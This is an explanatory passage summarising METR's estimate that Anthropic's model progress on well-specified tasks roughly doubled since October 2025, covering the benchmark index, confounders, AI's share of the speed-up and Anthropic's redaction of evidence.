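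METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines benchmark scores and has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

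Changes in customers or their tasks can't affect these benchmark scores, but the estimate still depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

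Access to internal data made METR confident that faster growth in training compute, an important confounder, didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, and would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

A doubling is much smaller than the increases in Anthropic's usage and output figures. Commits per engineer rose fivefold in about six months, and agents came to work six times as many hours as employees. The baselines differ, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to treat agent hours or code as a measure of research progress.

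Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information, redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the size of the speed-up.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, but that a private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".
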